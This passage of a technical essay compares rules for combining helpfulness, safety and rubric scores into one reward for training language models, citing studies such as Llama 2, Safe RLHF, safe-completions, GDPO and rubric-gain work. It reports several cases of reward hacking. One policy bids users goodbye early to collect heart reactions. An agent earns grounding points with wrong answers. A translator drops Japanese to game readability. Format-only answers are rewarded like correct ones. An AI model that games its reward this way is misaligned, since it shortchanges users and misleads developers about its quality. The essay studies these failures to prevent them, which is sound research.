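|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| Safety | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 | C |
| Equal-weighted sum | 0.675 | 0.65 | 0.625 | A |
| Llama 2's switch, ordinary prompt | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| Llama 2's switch, prompt tagged as risky | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 | C |
| Most helpful with safety at least 0.9 | below limit | below limit | 0.30 | C |
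| Product | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.285 | B |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | B |
| Log-probability of being good on both | −0.97 | −0.87 | −1.26 | B |

Every answer wins under at least two of the rules. Which answer should win depends on how much harm the details in A could do, and each rule builds in an assumption about that harm.

### The weighted sum

In the most common rule, each score sₖ has a fixed weight wₖ:

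reward = Σₖ wₖ sₖ

The HelpSteer2 reward and the standard rubric reward are both weighted sums, and so is ArmoRM's for any given prompt. Raising score k by 0.1 adds 0.1 × wₖ to the reward, whatever the other scores are. A weighted sum therefore assumes that the value of a gain on one attribute doesn't depend on the others. This is roughly true of spelling and formatting, since better spelling improves an answer however it is formatted.

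A weighted sum gives an increase in helpfulness the same value whatever the safety score, which is wrong. Suppose that the instructions in answer A contain a mistake that would make the theft fail, and that correcting it raises helpfulness from 0.65 to 0.95. This correction makes the answer worse, whereas the same correction in an answer about repairing one's own car would make it better. The equal-weighted sum rises by 0.15 in both cases. It would fall for answer A only if the correction also lowered the safety score by more than 0.3.

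Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. A wins when safety has less than 53.8% of the weight, and C wins when safety has more than 54.5%. B, which many people would choose, wins only in the narrow range between those values. This is an example of a general limit on the trade-offs that a weighted sum can reach.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a similar problem in training an agent that uses tools. The reward was the sum of points for answering correctly, grounding the answer in evidence, keeping costs low, avoiding redundant steps and taking valid actions. This worked better than rewarding correctness alone. But the agent could earn the grounding points with a wrong answer, and points for good behaviour were often easier to get than points for a correct answer.

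Meta encountered a related problem with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3 70B on three objectives: helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7; safety, with a weight of 0.3; and the predicted probability that a user would react to the answer with a heart, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, a heart weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

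With the larger weight, the policy also began to say goodbye to users who hadn't finished talking. Users tend to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. The share of the policy's answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

The team trained each objective on its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced the objectives across training as a whole, not within each answer. Answers to the prompts used for the heart reward got no helpfulness score, so a premature goodbye was not penalized for being unhelpful. Han and colleagues suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of mixing the objectives linearly.

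### Llama 2's switch

Meta had already used a conditional rule two years earlier. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, kept separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but in the PPO stage of training, each answer's reward came from only one of them:

reward = safety score, if the prompt has a risk tag or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

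The tags marked prompts that might draw an unsafe answer. After choosing the score, the team converted it from the 0-to-1 scale back to an unbounded one and standardised it. These steps made training more stable and balanced the reward against the KL penalty.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it. On a prompt without a tag, the other 45% would receive their helpfulness scores as rewards, so the rule depends heavily on the tags. In the car theft example, tagging the prompt changes the winner from A to C.

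The switch gives no weight to helpfulness on risky prompts, and none to safety on ordinary prompts once the safety score passes 0.15. The reward can therefore jump at that threshold. On an ordinary prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, and 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. The switch can also compare one answer's safety score with another's helpfulness score. On an ordinary prompt, a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a higher reward than a harmless but useless one with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

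The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer conditional rule that largely avoids this second problem by capping the reward of bad answers:

reward = min(−10, helpfulness), if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe

reward = min(−5, helpfulness), if the answer is a refusal

reward = helpfulness, otherwise

A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, determines which case applies. As long as ordinary helpfulness scores stay above −5, an acceptable answer always scores higher than a refusal, and a refusal always scores higher than an unsafe answer. The rule penalizes refusals even when refusing is the right response, so it relies on the policy finding something safe and useful to say. The team used this rule to train Qwen3-4B because they were concerned that rewarding safety alone would degrade the model.

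### A limit on average cost

A developer can also set a limit on harm and make the policy as helpful as possible within it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) does this with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. People compared pairs of answers on each quality separately and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Setting a limit requires these labels, because comparisons alone don't determine where zero lies on the cost scale. The team trained the cost model to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

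Ideally, the cost of every answer would be zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a condition on every answer that a policy might write, so the team limited the average instead:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

Here d is a safety margin that the developer chooses, and a larger d demands a lower average cost. To train a policy under this limit, the team used the Lagrangian method, a standard technique for optimizing under constraints:

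min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of: −(average helpfulness) + λ × (average cost + d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily harm is penalized. At any moment, the policy trains on the weighted sum helpfulness − λ × cost, where cost measures harm. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average cost is under it.

In the car theft example, suppose the average safety score must be at least 0.9 and the policy trains on helpfulness + λ × safety. With λ = 1, A has the highest reward, but its safety score is only 0.40, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1.17, B has the highest reward, but its safety score of 0.70 is still too low, so λ keeps rising. Past 1.2, C has the highest reward, and its safety score of 0.95 is above the limit, so λ falls. Ideally, λ settles at 1.2, where B and C have equal rewards, and the policy writes C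 80% of the time and B otherwise. Its average safety is then exactly 0.9 and its average helpfulness is 0.36. If every answer had to meet the limit, only C would be allowed, and helpfulness would be 0.30.

The final λ is an ordinary weight, so in theory a developer who guessed it correctly could have used a fixed weighted sum from the start. Dai and colleagues trained policies with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Policies with weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still improved less than Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4's comparisons. Seven values leave wide gaps in that range, so the experiment is better evidence that the right weight is hard to guess than that no fixed weight would work.

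The team repeated the process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators rated the final policy much more helpful. Each round collected new comparisons, and the later rounds added new adversarial prompts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rule alone.

A limit on the average also lets safe answers offset unsafe ones. If nine answers have a cost of −3 and the tenth has a cost of 20, the average is −0.7 and the policy meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) named this "safety compensation" and proposed going back to a condition on each answer. The result depends on the cost model, which distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones with 95.6% accuracy in the first round of Safe RLHF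 and about 85% in the next two.

The method also does not guarantee that the trained policy meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses a statistical test to bound the chance of a violation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

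λ can also grow so large that it ruins the policy. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the method to models that read images as well as text, and found that they had to cap λ to prevent collapse. In their training runs, λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while the policy became safer, then oscillated, and finally fell to zero. At zero, the limit no longer affects training, because the policy meets it without a penalty. A cap has a cost of its own, since a policy that still gains from harmful answers at the maximum price will go on exceeding the limit.

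Ji and colleagues also compared the moving λ with fixed weights on one of their models, Qwen2-VL-7B. Results with fixed weights depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the moving λ, the policy won about 70% of comparisons with the original model on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value of λ.

### The product of helpfulness and safety

OpenAI multiplied the two scores to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward for prompts related to safety:

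reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and in between for borderline violations. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives.

OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made their behaviour depend on wording. For example, the o3 model fully answered a neutral, technical question about the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge, but refused a blunter question that asked for the same information. The new reward scores the answer itself, so the user's phrasing matters less.

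Multiplying the scores makes the value of helpfulness depend on safety. Raising helpfulness by 0.3 adds 0.285 to the reward if the answer's safety score is 0.95, 0.03 if it is 0.10, and nothing if it is 0. That is closer to what people want than a weighted sum, but more helpfulness still never lowers the reward, so correcting the car thief's instructions would raise the product unless the safety score also fell.

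Multiplying scores also lets a high score on one attribute compensate for a low score on another. In the car theft example, A scores 0.38 and beats C, which scores 0.285. A perfectly safe alternative beats a direct answer only if its helpfulness is greater than the direct answer's helpfulness multiplied by the direct answer's safety. If the direct answer scores 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, the alternative needs a helpfulness score above 0.4. This is why indirect helpfulness matters. If a refusal scored zero on helpfulness, its reward would be zero, the same as for a severe violation, and training would not favor refusing.

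Multiplying scores also assumes that zero means "worthless" on both scales. Adding 1 to every score in the car theft example doesn't change the order under a weighted sum, but it changes the winner under the product, where A now scores 2.73 and B 2.72. Raw Bradley-Terry scores are unsuitable for multiplication because their zero is arbitrary and they can be negative, so two bad scores could multiply to a good one.

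Other developers have multiplied scores so that the reward for one depends on the others. *SAIL-RL* (2025), a method for models that read images, trains a model to decide whether a question needs extended reasoning, to reason well and to answer correctly. It multiplies the scores for these steps so that a correct answer can't make up for a bad decision or faulty reasoning.

### What the safe-completions experiments found

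Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse or comply, and the other learned safe-completions. The second pair consisted of o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which also differ in many other ways.

The team tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers per prompt. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use, meaning the information could serve legitimate or harmful ends. It graded each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and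 by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts comes partly from the grading scale. A flat refusal gets 1, safety advice gets 2, and a concrete alternative gets 3. A model that learns to add alternatives to its refusals will therefore gain a point or two, whether or not a person with malicious intent finds them helpful.

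Human reviewers gave an independent check. Between three and five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Measure | Controlled, refusal training | Controlled, safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

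Remaining failures were also less serious. In the controlled pair, reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe after safe-completion training. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training led to slightly more unsafe answers only on malicious prompts about illicit activities. Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably mild.

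These results are good evidence for the training method as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completions model learned from examples of three kinds of response (a direct answer, a partial answer within safety limits, and a refusal with alternatives), while the older method trained models only to comply or refuse. The reward also gave credit for indirect help and graded violations by severity. Any of these changes could have produced much of the improvement. A direct test would keep them all but replace the product with a weighted sum. Yuan and colleagues did not report such a test.

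### The minimum score

The strictest simple rule gives an answer the score of its worst attribute:

reward = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Ranking responses by their lowest score assumes that a strength on one attribute can never make up for a weakness on another. In the car theft example, B wins because its lower score is 0.60, compared with 0.40 for A and 0.30 for C. Some papers call this rule Tchebycheff aggregation.

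Taking the lowest score suits mathematical proofs, where one wrong step makes the whole argument invalid. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) scores the steps of a solution separately and uses the lowest score for the whole solution. The paper compared this rule with others by using the reward model to choose the best of up to 128 solutions. The maximum did badly. The average did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper kept the minimum as its default because it fits the logic of a proof. One explanation for the average's advantage is that step scores contain errors, and a single mistaken low score determines the minimum but barely changes the average.

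*FACES* (2026), a study of models that give emotional support, compared four rules on the same set of candidate answers, each with scores on five qualities. It kept the top quarter under each rule and counted the critical failures that remained:

| Rule | Mean strategy score | Mean outcome score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted average | 0.325 | 0.328 | 2.4% |
| Geometric mean | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0.0% |
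| Minimum | 0.314 | 0.311 | 0.0% |

The strategy score measures whether the type of support was appropriate, and the outcome score measures whether the final response was helpful. The fourth rule uses these two scores as multipliers that act as gates. It also let through no critical failures, and it had the highest strategy and outcome scores of the four, which was nearly guaranteed because it selects answers on those scores. The rules that stop high scores from making up for low ones removed the worst answers but slightly lowered average quality. *FACES* compared the rules on existing answers and did not train a separate policy on each, so it doesn't show how a policy would respond to them.

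When the reward is the minimum score, improving any attribute except the weakest leaves it unchanged. Raising B's safety from 0.70 to 0.95 would add nothing to its reward. The problem is worse with yes-or-no verdicts, where both the minimum and the product are 1 if the answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. If a policy meets each of seven criteria half the time, independently, only one answer in 128 meets all seven. With 16 answers per prompt, the number Gunjal and colleagues use, all 16 score zero on 88% of prompts, and GRPO learns nothing from those prompts. For this reason, some rubric methods apply these strict rules only within small groups of criteria, or where one criterion depends on another.

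Scores with intermediate values avoid much of the problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) studied how to shorten answers without making them worse. One approach is a gate, which gives credit for brevity only if the answer is good enough. The paper proved that multiplying the quality reward by a brevity factor is equivalent to such a gate when quality is either 0 or 1. When quality can take values in between, multiplication acts as a softer gate. In RLHF training, the softer gate matched ordinary GRPO on the main reward while shortening the answers. Gates with a hard threshold scored lower and made answers too short.

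### The probability of being good on every attribute

Developers choose most of these rules by judgement. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives one from a defined goal, which is a policy whose answers are good on every attribute. An answer counts as good on an attribute if a person would prefer it to some reference answer on that attribute.

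If rₖ is an answer's raw score on attribute k and rₖʳᵉᶠ is the reference answer's score, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that the answer is good on that attribute:

pₖ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rₖ − rₖʳᵉᶠ)))

If the judgements on different attributes are independent for any given answer, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the pₖ. The reward is the logarithm of that product, which is a sum:

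reward = Σₖ log pₖ

The sigmoid turns the raw gap into pₖ, so this is the sum of log-sigmoid rewards. The rule uses the logarithm because the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β). With β = 1, that factor equals the probability that the answer is good on every attribute.

Wang and colleagues compared the log-sigmoid rule with a weighted sum using two answers. The first has a probability of 0.9 of being good on each of two attributes, and the second has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so training on the sum treats them the same. Their probabilities of being good on both attributes are 0.81 and 0.45, so the log-sigmoid rule favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

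The car theft answers show a larger reversal. If the scores in the table are probabilities of being good, the corresponding raw scores add up to 2.54 for A, 2.10 for C and 1.25 for B. This sum ranks B last, while the log-sigmoid rule ranks it first.

The log-sigmoid rule works like a weighted sum whose weights change from answer to answer. The weight on attribute k, the rate at which the reward rises with the raw score, is 1 − pₖ, so an attribute counts for less the better the answer already does on it. Safety has a weight of 0.60 for answer A and 0.05 for answer C, while helpfulness has a weight of 0.05 for A and 0.70 for C. The rule also limits the reward for pushing one score to an extreme. Raising pₖ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes an answer 10 times as likely under the raw score but only 1.01 times as likely under the log-sigmoid score.

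This rule and the product of the same probabilities always rank answers the same way, but they affect training differently. An answer with scores of 0.95 and 0.001 has a product of about 0.001, only 0.42 below B's. The log of that product is −6.96, which is 6.1 below B's. With the log, one such answer in a GRPO group would greatly increase the group's standard deviation, which would shrink the differences among the other answers after normalization.

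The team tested the rule on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the policy. The reference for harmlessness was the original model's median score. For helpfulness, it was the median when the team selected among sampled answers and the 75th percentile when they trained with PPO. With a larger reward model that was not used in training, they measured how often an answer beat the original model's median on both attributes. The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums.

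The log-sigmoid rule did better than the baseline at every strength of the KL penalty. It did better even in policies that had moved little from the original model, where there is little reward hacking, so the advantage probably came from how the rule treats unbalanced answers. The gap widened in policies that had moved further, as the baseline's quality fell.

In separate runs on harmlessness alone, the transformed reward made the policy less likely to tell users to consult a professional, a habit Bai and colleagues had seen in their early policies. The reference answers in those runs were variations of "I can't answer that", so a policy gained little reward by being more cautious than a plain refusal.

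The experiment's design favours the log-sigmoid rule in two ways. It counted a response as successful if it was good on both attributes, which is what the rule optimizes, and a developer willing to trade one attribute for the other would want a different measure. The larger reward model was also trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

Developers using this rule still have to choose trade-offs. Lowering the reference score for one attribute makes that attribute easier to satisfy and shifts training toward the others, much as lowering its weight would. The team raised the helpfulness reference for PPO because the best fixed weight on helpfulness was higher there. In tests on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid function without a reference score did worse than the raw reward, because a raw score of zero has no particular meaning.

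The assumption that judgements are independent is the hardest to check. Suppose that 60% of people find answer B helpful and 70% find it safe. If the judgements are independent, 42% find it both. But if everyone who finds it helpful also finds it safe, 60% do, and if nobody objects to it on both grounds, only 30% do. The highest possible share is the minimum of the two scores. The lowest is their sum minus one, which ranks these answers in the same order as an equal-weighted sum. For answer A, the share is between 35% and 40%.

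Whether A or B is more likely to be both helpful and safe therefore depends on how much the two judgements overlap, which can't be worked out from two separate scores. In the car theft example, the judgements probably conflict. Readers who notice that the instructions would work are likely to call the answer helpful but unsafe, and those who don't may call it useless but harmless. Developers could settle the question by asking people directly whether an answer is both helpful and safe, but they would need new labels for every combination of attributes they care about.

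## How scale and weights decide each attribute's influence

An attribute's influence on the reward depends on both its weight and how much its score varies, because the weight multiplies the score. If helpfulness scores run from 0 to 10 and safety scores from 0 to 1, equal weights give safety little influence. Converting both to the same range doesn't fully solve this, because scores with the same range can still vary by very different amounts, as the coherence and helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 do.

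### Reward gain

In rubric rewards, the judge can cause this problem. Many rubric rewards use the judge's confidence as the score for a criterion, and a judge is more decisive about some criteria than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured this with a quantity they call reward gain:

gain = average score when answers meet the criterion − average score when they don't

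Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria with gains of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, and every unmet criterion scores 0.

| Criterion | Gain | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | met: 1.0 | unmet: 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | unmet: 0 | met: 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | unmet: 0 | met: 0.2 |
| Reward (average) | | 0.33 | 0.13 |

B meets twice as many criteria, but A gets 2.5 times the reward. To put B ahead, a developer would have to cut the weight on criterion 1 to less than 0.4 times the weight on each of the others. A wins only because the judge gives more extreme scores on criterion 1, though A might deserve to win if that criterion were the correct dose of a drug.

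Yes-or-no verdicts can also have unequal gains. Their gain is how often the judge credits answers that meet the criterion minus how often it credits answers that don't, so it varies with the judge's error rates. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37. Some of that spread is chance, because each estimate uses only the few answers to a single prompt.

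Fan and colleagues then split the reward difference between two answers into three terms. For answers B and A and a rubric of K criteria:

reward(B) − reward(A) = base + imbalance + noise

base = average gain × (criteria B meets − criteria A meets) / K

imbalance = Σₖ (gainₖ − average gain) × tₖ / K

Here tₖ is 1 if only B meets criterion k, −1 if only A does, and 0 otherwise. The noise term combines each score's deviation from the judge's average for met or unmet cases. In the example, the average gain is 0.47, which makes the base term +0.16 in B's favour. The imbalance term is −0.36 and the noise is zero, so the total is −0.20.

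The imbalance term can also be positive if the better answer meets the high-gain criteria. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the rewards ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

### Equalizing the gains

The obvious fix is to rescale every criterion so that its gain is 1:

equalized score = (score − average score when unmet) / gain

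This requires knowing which answers meet which criteria, so the team used PointRubric, a dataset from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that labels whether each answer meets each criterion. They also built a harder test from RubricHub, with 16 criteria and six answers per prompt and labels from a model's review. They measured the share of prompts for which the rewards ranked all the answers correctly, from most criteria met to fewest. The raw score is the logarithm of the odds that the judge outputs yes, and the probability score converts those odds to a number between 0 and 1.

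| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Raw, equalized | Probabilities | Probabilities, equalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 70.3% | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub | 14.9% | 12.4% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 79.1% | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub | 37.0% | 22.0% | 36.1% | 30.6% |

Equalizing worsened the ranking in all eight comparisons, even with true labels. It changed the result for yes-or-no verdicts by less than a point in either direction.

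Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to noise, which grows when scores are divided by a small gain. Suppose the judge's scores on all three criteria in the example vary randomly by about 0.1. Dividing by a gain of 0.2 raises the noise on criteria 2 and 3 to 0.5, while the noise on criterion 1 stays at 0.1. A small gain often means that the judge can hardly tell met cases from unmet ones, so equalizing gives more influence to the least reliable verdicts.

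The procedure probably exaggerates the drop for raw scores. When all or none of the answers to a prompt met a criterion, the team could not estimate a gain and left that criterion's scores unscaled. Raw gains averaged about 22 with Mistral-7B, so random variation on an unscaled criterion could easily outweigh an equalized criterion, whose gain is 1. Probabilities already lie between 0 and 1, which limits this effect, so their smaller losses of 0.9 to 5.5 points are the better estimate of the harm.

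### Clipping extreme scores

The remedy that Fan and colleagues propose leaves the gains unequal but limits how much any one criterion can contribute. They call it Dual-Center Clipping. For each prompt, the method sorts all the judge's scores, across every answer and criterion, and splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster. It chooses the split that minimises the total distance between the scores and the median of their cluster. The two medians, c₋ and c₊, then become limits:

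clipped score = min(c₊, max(c₋, score))

The reward is the average, or weighted average, of the clipped scores. With K equally weighted criteria and scores clipped to [c₋, c₊], no criterion can change the difference in reward between two answers by more than (c₊ − c₋)/K.

Whether clipping corrects a wrong ranking depends on the other answers in the group. If the group contains only A and B from the example, the best split puts the score of 1.0 in its own cluster. The upper limit c₊ is then 1.0, so clipping changes nothing and A still gets the higher reward. If the group has one answer like A and three like B, most scores in the high cluster are 0.2. The upper limit then falls to 0.2, and A's reward drops to 0.07, below B's 0.13.

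Clipping raised the share of correctly ordered prompts by 0.5 to 1.9 points in three of the four settings and by 5.1 points with Qwen3.6-27B on the RubricHub test. Across all 1,964 cases, raw scores ordered 961 correctly and clipped scores 1,007. Capping only the high scores gave 1,004, so the lower limit added almost nothing. Replacing Mistral-7B with the larger judge raised the share far more, by 9.6 points on PointRubric and 22 on RubricHub.

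The effect in training was larger. The team trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and three runs for each method. On WritingBench, a writing test scored by a separate critic model, the model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores, 48.5 on probabilities and 52.2 on clipped scores. The standard deviation across each method's three runs was less than half a point, so clipping's advantage is reliable for this policy and judge, though nobody has shown that it carries over to others. Training may benefit more because GRPO uses the size of the gaps between rewards, which an extreme score distorts even when the order is right.

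The same study tested a rubric's official importance weights, which were 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones. These weights also defined the correct ranking, so using them in the reward should have helped. Compared with equal weights, they lowered the share of correctly ordered prompts in four of ten settings and changed nothing in two. A criterion's influence is its weight times its gain, and the official weights account only for importance. Weights fitted to labelled data, as in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, can compensate for differences in gain. In this study, fitted weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten settings.

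### Rubric Response Theory

Adding up verdicts also treats every combination with the same total as equally good. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced the sum with a method from educational testing, where a student's answers are evidence about one underlying ability. In their Rubric Response Theory, each answer has a hidden quality z, and each criterion j has a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good answers from poor ones:

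P(an answer of quality z meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ (z − bⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when quality matches difficulty. The reward is the quality that best explains all of the answer's verdicts together:

reward = the z that maximises Σⱼ log P(verdict j, given z) − z²/(2σ²)

The last term encodes the assumption that most answers are near average, with σ as the spread. A small network predicts difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and the team updates it during training with the judge's new verdicts. If the method used the logistic curve instead, which is also common in testing, it would rank answers by another weighted sum, the total discrimination of the criteria each answer meets.

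Meeting one more criterion always raises this reward, but a hard criterion raises it more than an easy one. Suppose a rubric has two criteria of difficulty 0 and a harder one, with every a and σ set to 1. If the harder criterion has difficulty 2, an answer that meets only that one gets 0.24, and an answer that meets only the other two gets 0.67. If it has difficulty 4, the first answer gets 0.78 and the second gets 0.76. An average answer would meet a criterion of difficulty 4 about three times in 100,000. If a judge decides that an answer met it but failed two much easier criteria, the judge has probably made a mistake, and the mistake would greatly increase the reward.

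The team trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Averaged over the datasets, the policy trained with the method met 75.1% of criteria, compared with 73.4% for ordinary GRPO on rubric points. The advantage was larger on the harder medical and science criteria, at 2.8 to 5.6 points. The method made almost no difference on two other policies (−0.2 points with Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 with Llama-3.1-8B). The gain of 1.7 points on one policy is weak evidence, because every condition had only one training run. In Yang and colleagues' dropout experiments, two runs of the same configuration differed by three points.

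The reduction in judging is more convincing. The model predicts which criteria will be most informative about the current answers, so the judge can skip the others. A policy trained with half of the criteria judged scored within 0.1 points of one trained by ordinary GRPO with all of them judged. Policies also wrote shorter answers than under ordinary GRPO in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset, a welcome contrast to the longer answers that Mahmoud and colleagues saw.

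The method assumes that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality, and that verdicts are otherwise independent. Yazdani and colleagues found that fitted quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts, and most of the rest was between criteria with similar wording. The rubrics they tested were mostly for science and medicine, where a knowledgeable answer tends to do well on everything. An answer about car theft becomes less safe as it becomes more useful to a thief, so no single quality explains both verdicts. The researchers suggest estimating several qualities for rubrics with such trade-offs, but a developer would then have to combine those too.

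### Summing before GRPO normalizes

Training itself adds another change of scale, because GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group. The common practice is to add up the separate scores before that step. In 2025, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved what this does to each score's influence. If the scores are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between score k and the final advantage is:

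correlation = standard deviation of score k / standard deviation of the total

For two scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training nearly ignores the first score.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more, and Llama-3.2-3B learned to raise it by avoiding difficult Japanese words until it eventually stopped writing Japanese. GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. When the researchers instead trained the model on the sum of separately normalized scores, it won 68.8%.

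NVIDIA's Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, looked at the information that the sum throws away. Take two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, so that each total is 0, 1 or 2. Whether the totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, GRPO gives the answers the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71. An answer that beats the other on both rewards gets no more credit than one that beats it on a single reward. GDPO, their method, normalizes each reward first:

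Aₖ = (rₖ − group average of rₖ) / group standard deviation of rₖ

advantage = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ

The last step rescales the advantages across the batch of prompts to keep their size stable. The answer that wins on both rewards then gets 1.41, and the answer that wins on one gets 0.71. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, gives a general proof that summing the scores before normalizing maps many combinations of scores to the same signal, and that normalizing each score separately generally doesn't.

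The next table shows four answers. Only answer I is correct, and answers II and III are wrong but have the right format.

| Answer | Correct | Right format | Sum | Advantage, sum first | Advantage, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| II and III | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

With the sum, training reinforces a correct answer and one that only has the right format equally. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this "profile aliasing" in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. Separate normalization favours answer I because correctness is the rarer success in this group. It doesn't take into account that correctness matters more, so if most answers were correct and few had the right format, it would favour format.

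Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. On tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The mathematics training used one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Models trained with GDPO broke the length limit less often in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but they were more accurate in only ten and less accurate in four.

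On the hard AIME competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B got 55.4% right before training with either method, but it exceeded the length limit on 86% of answers. Training brought almost all answers within the limit but lowered accuracy to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO.

Some GRPO variants drop the division by the standard deviation, which is a simpler way to keep rewards of 0 and 1 distinct from rewards of 0 and 2. In the tool-use experiment, the policies trained this way never learned the required format and scored 0% on it.

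### What separate normalization leaves unsolved

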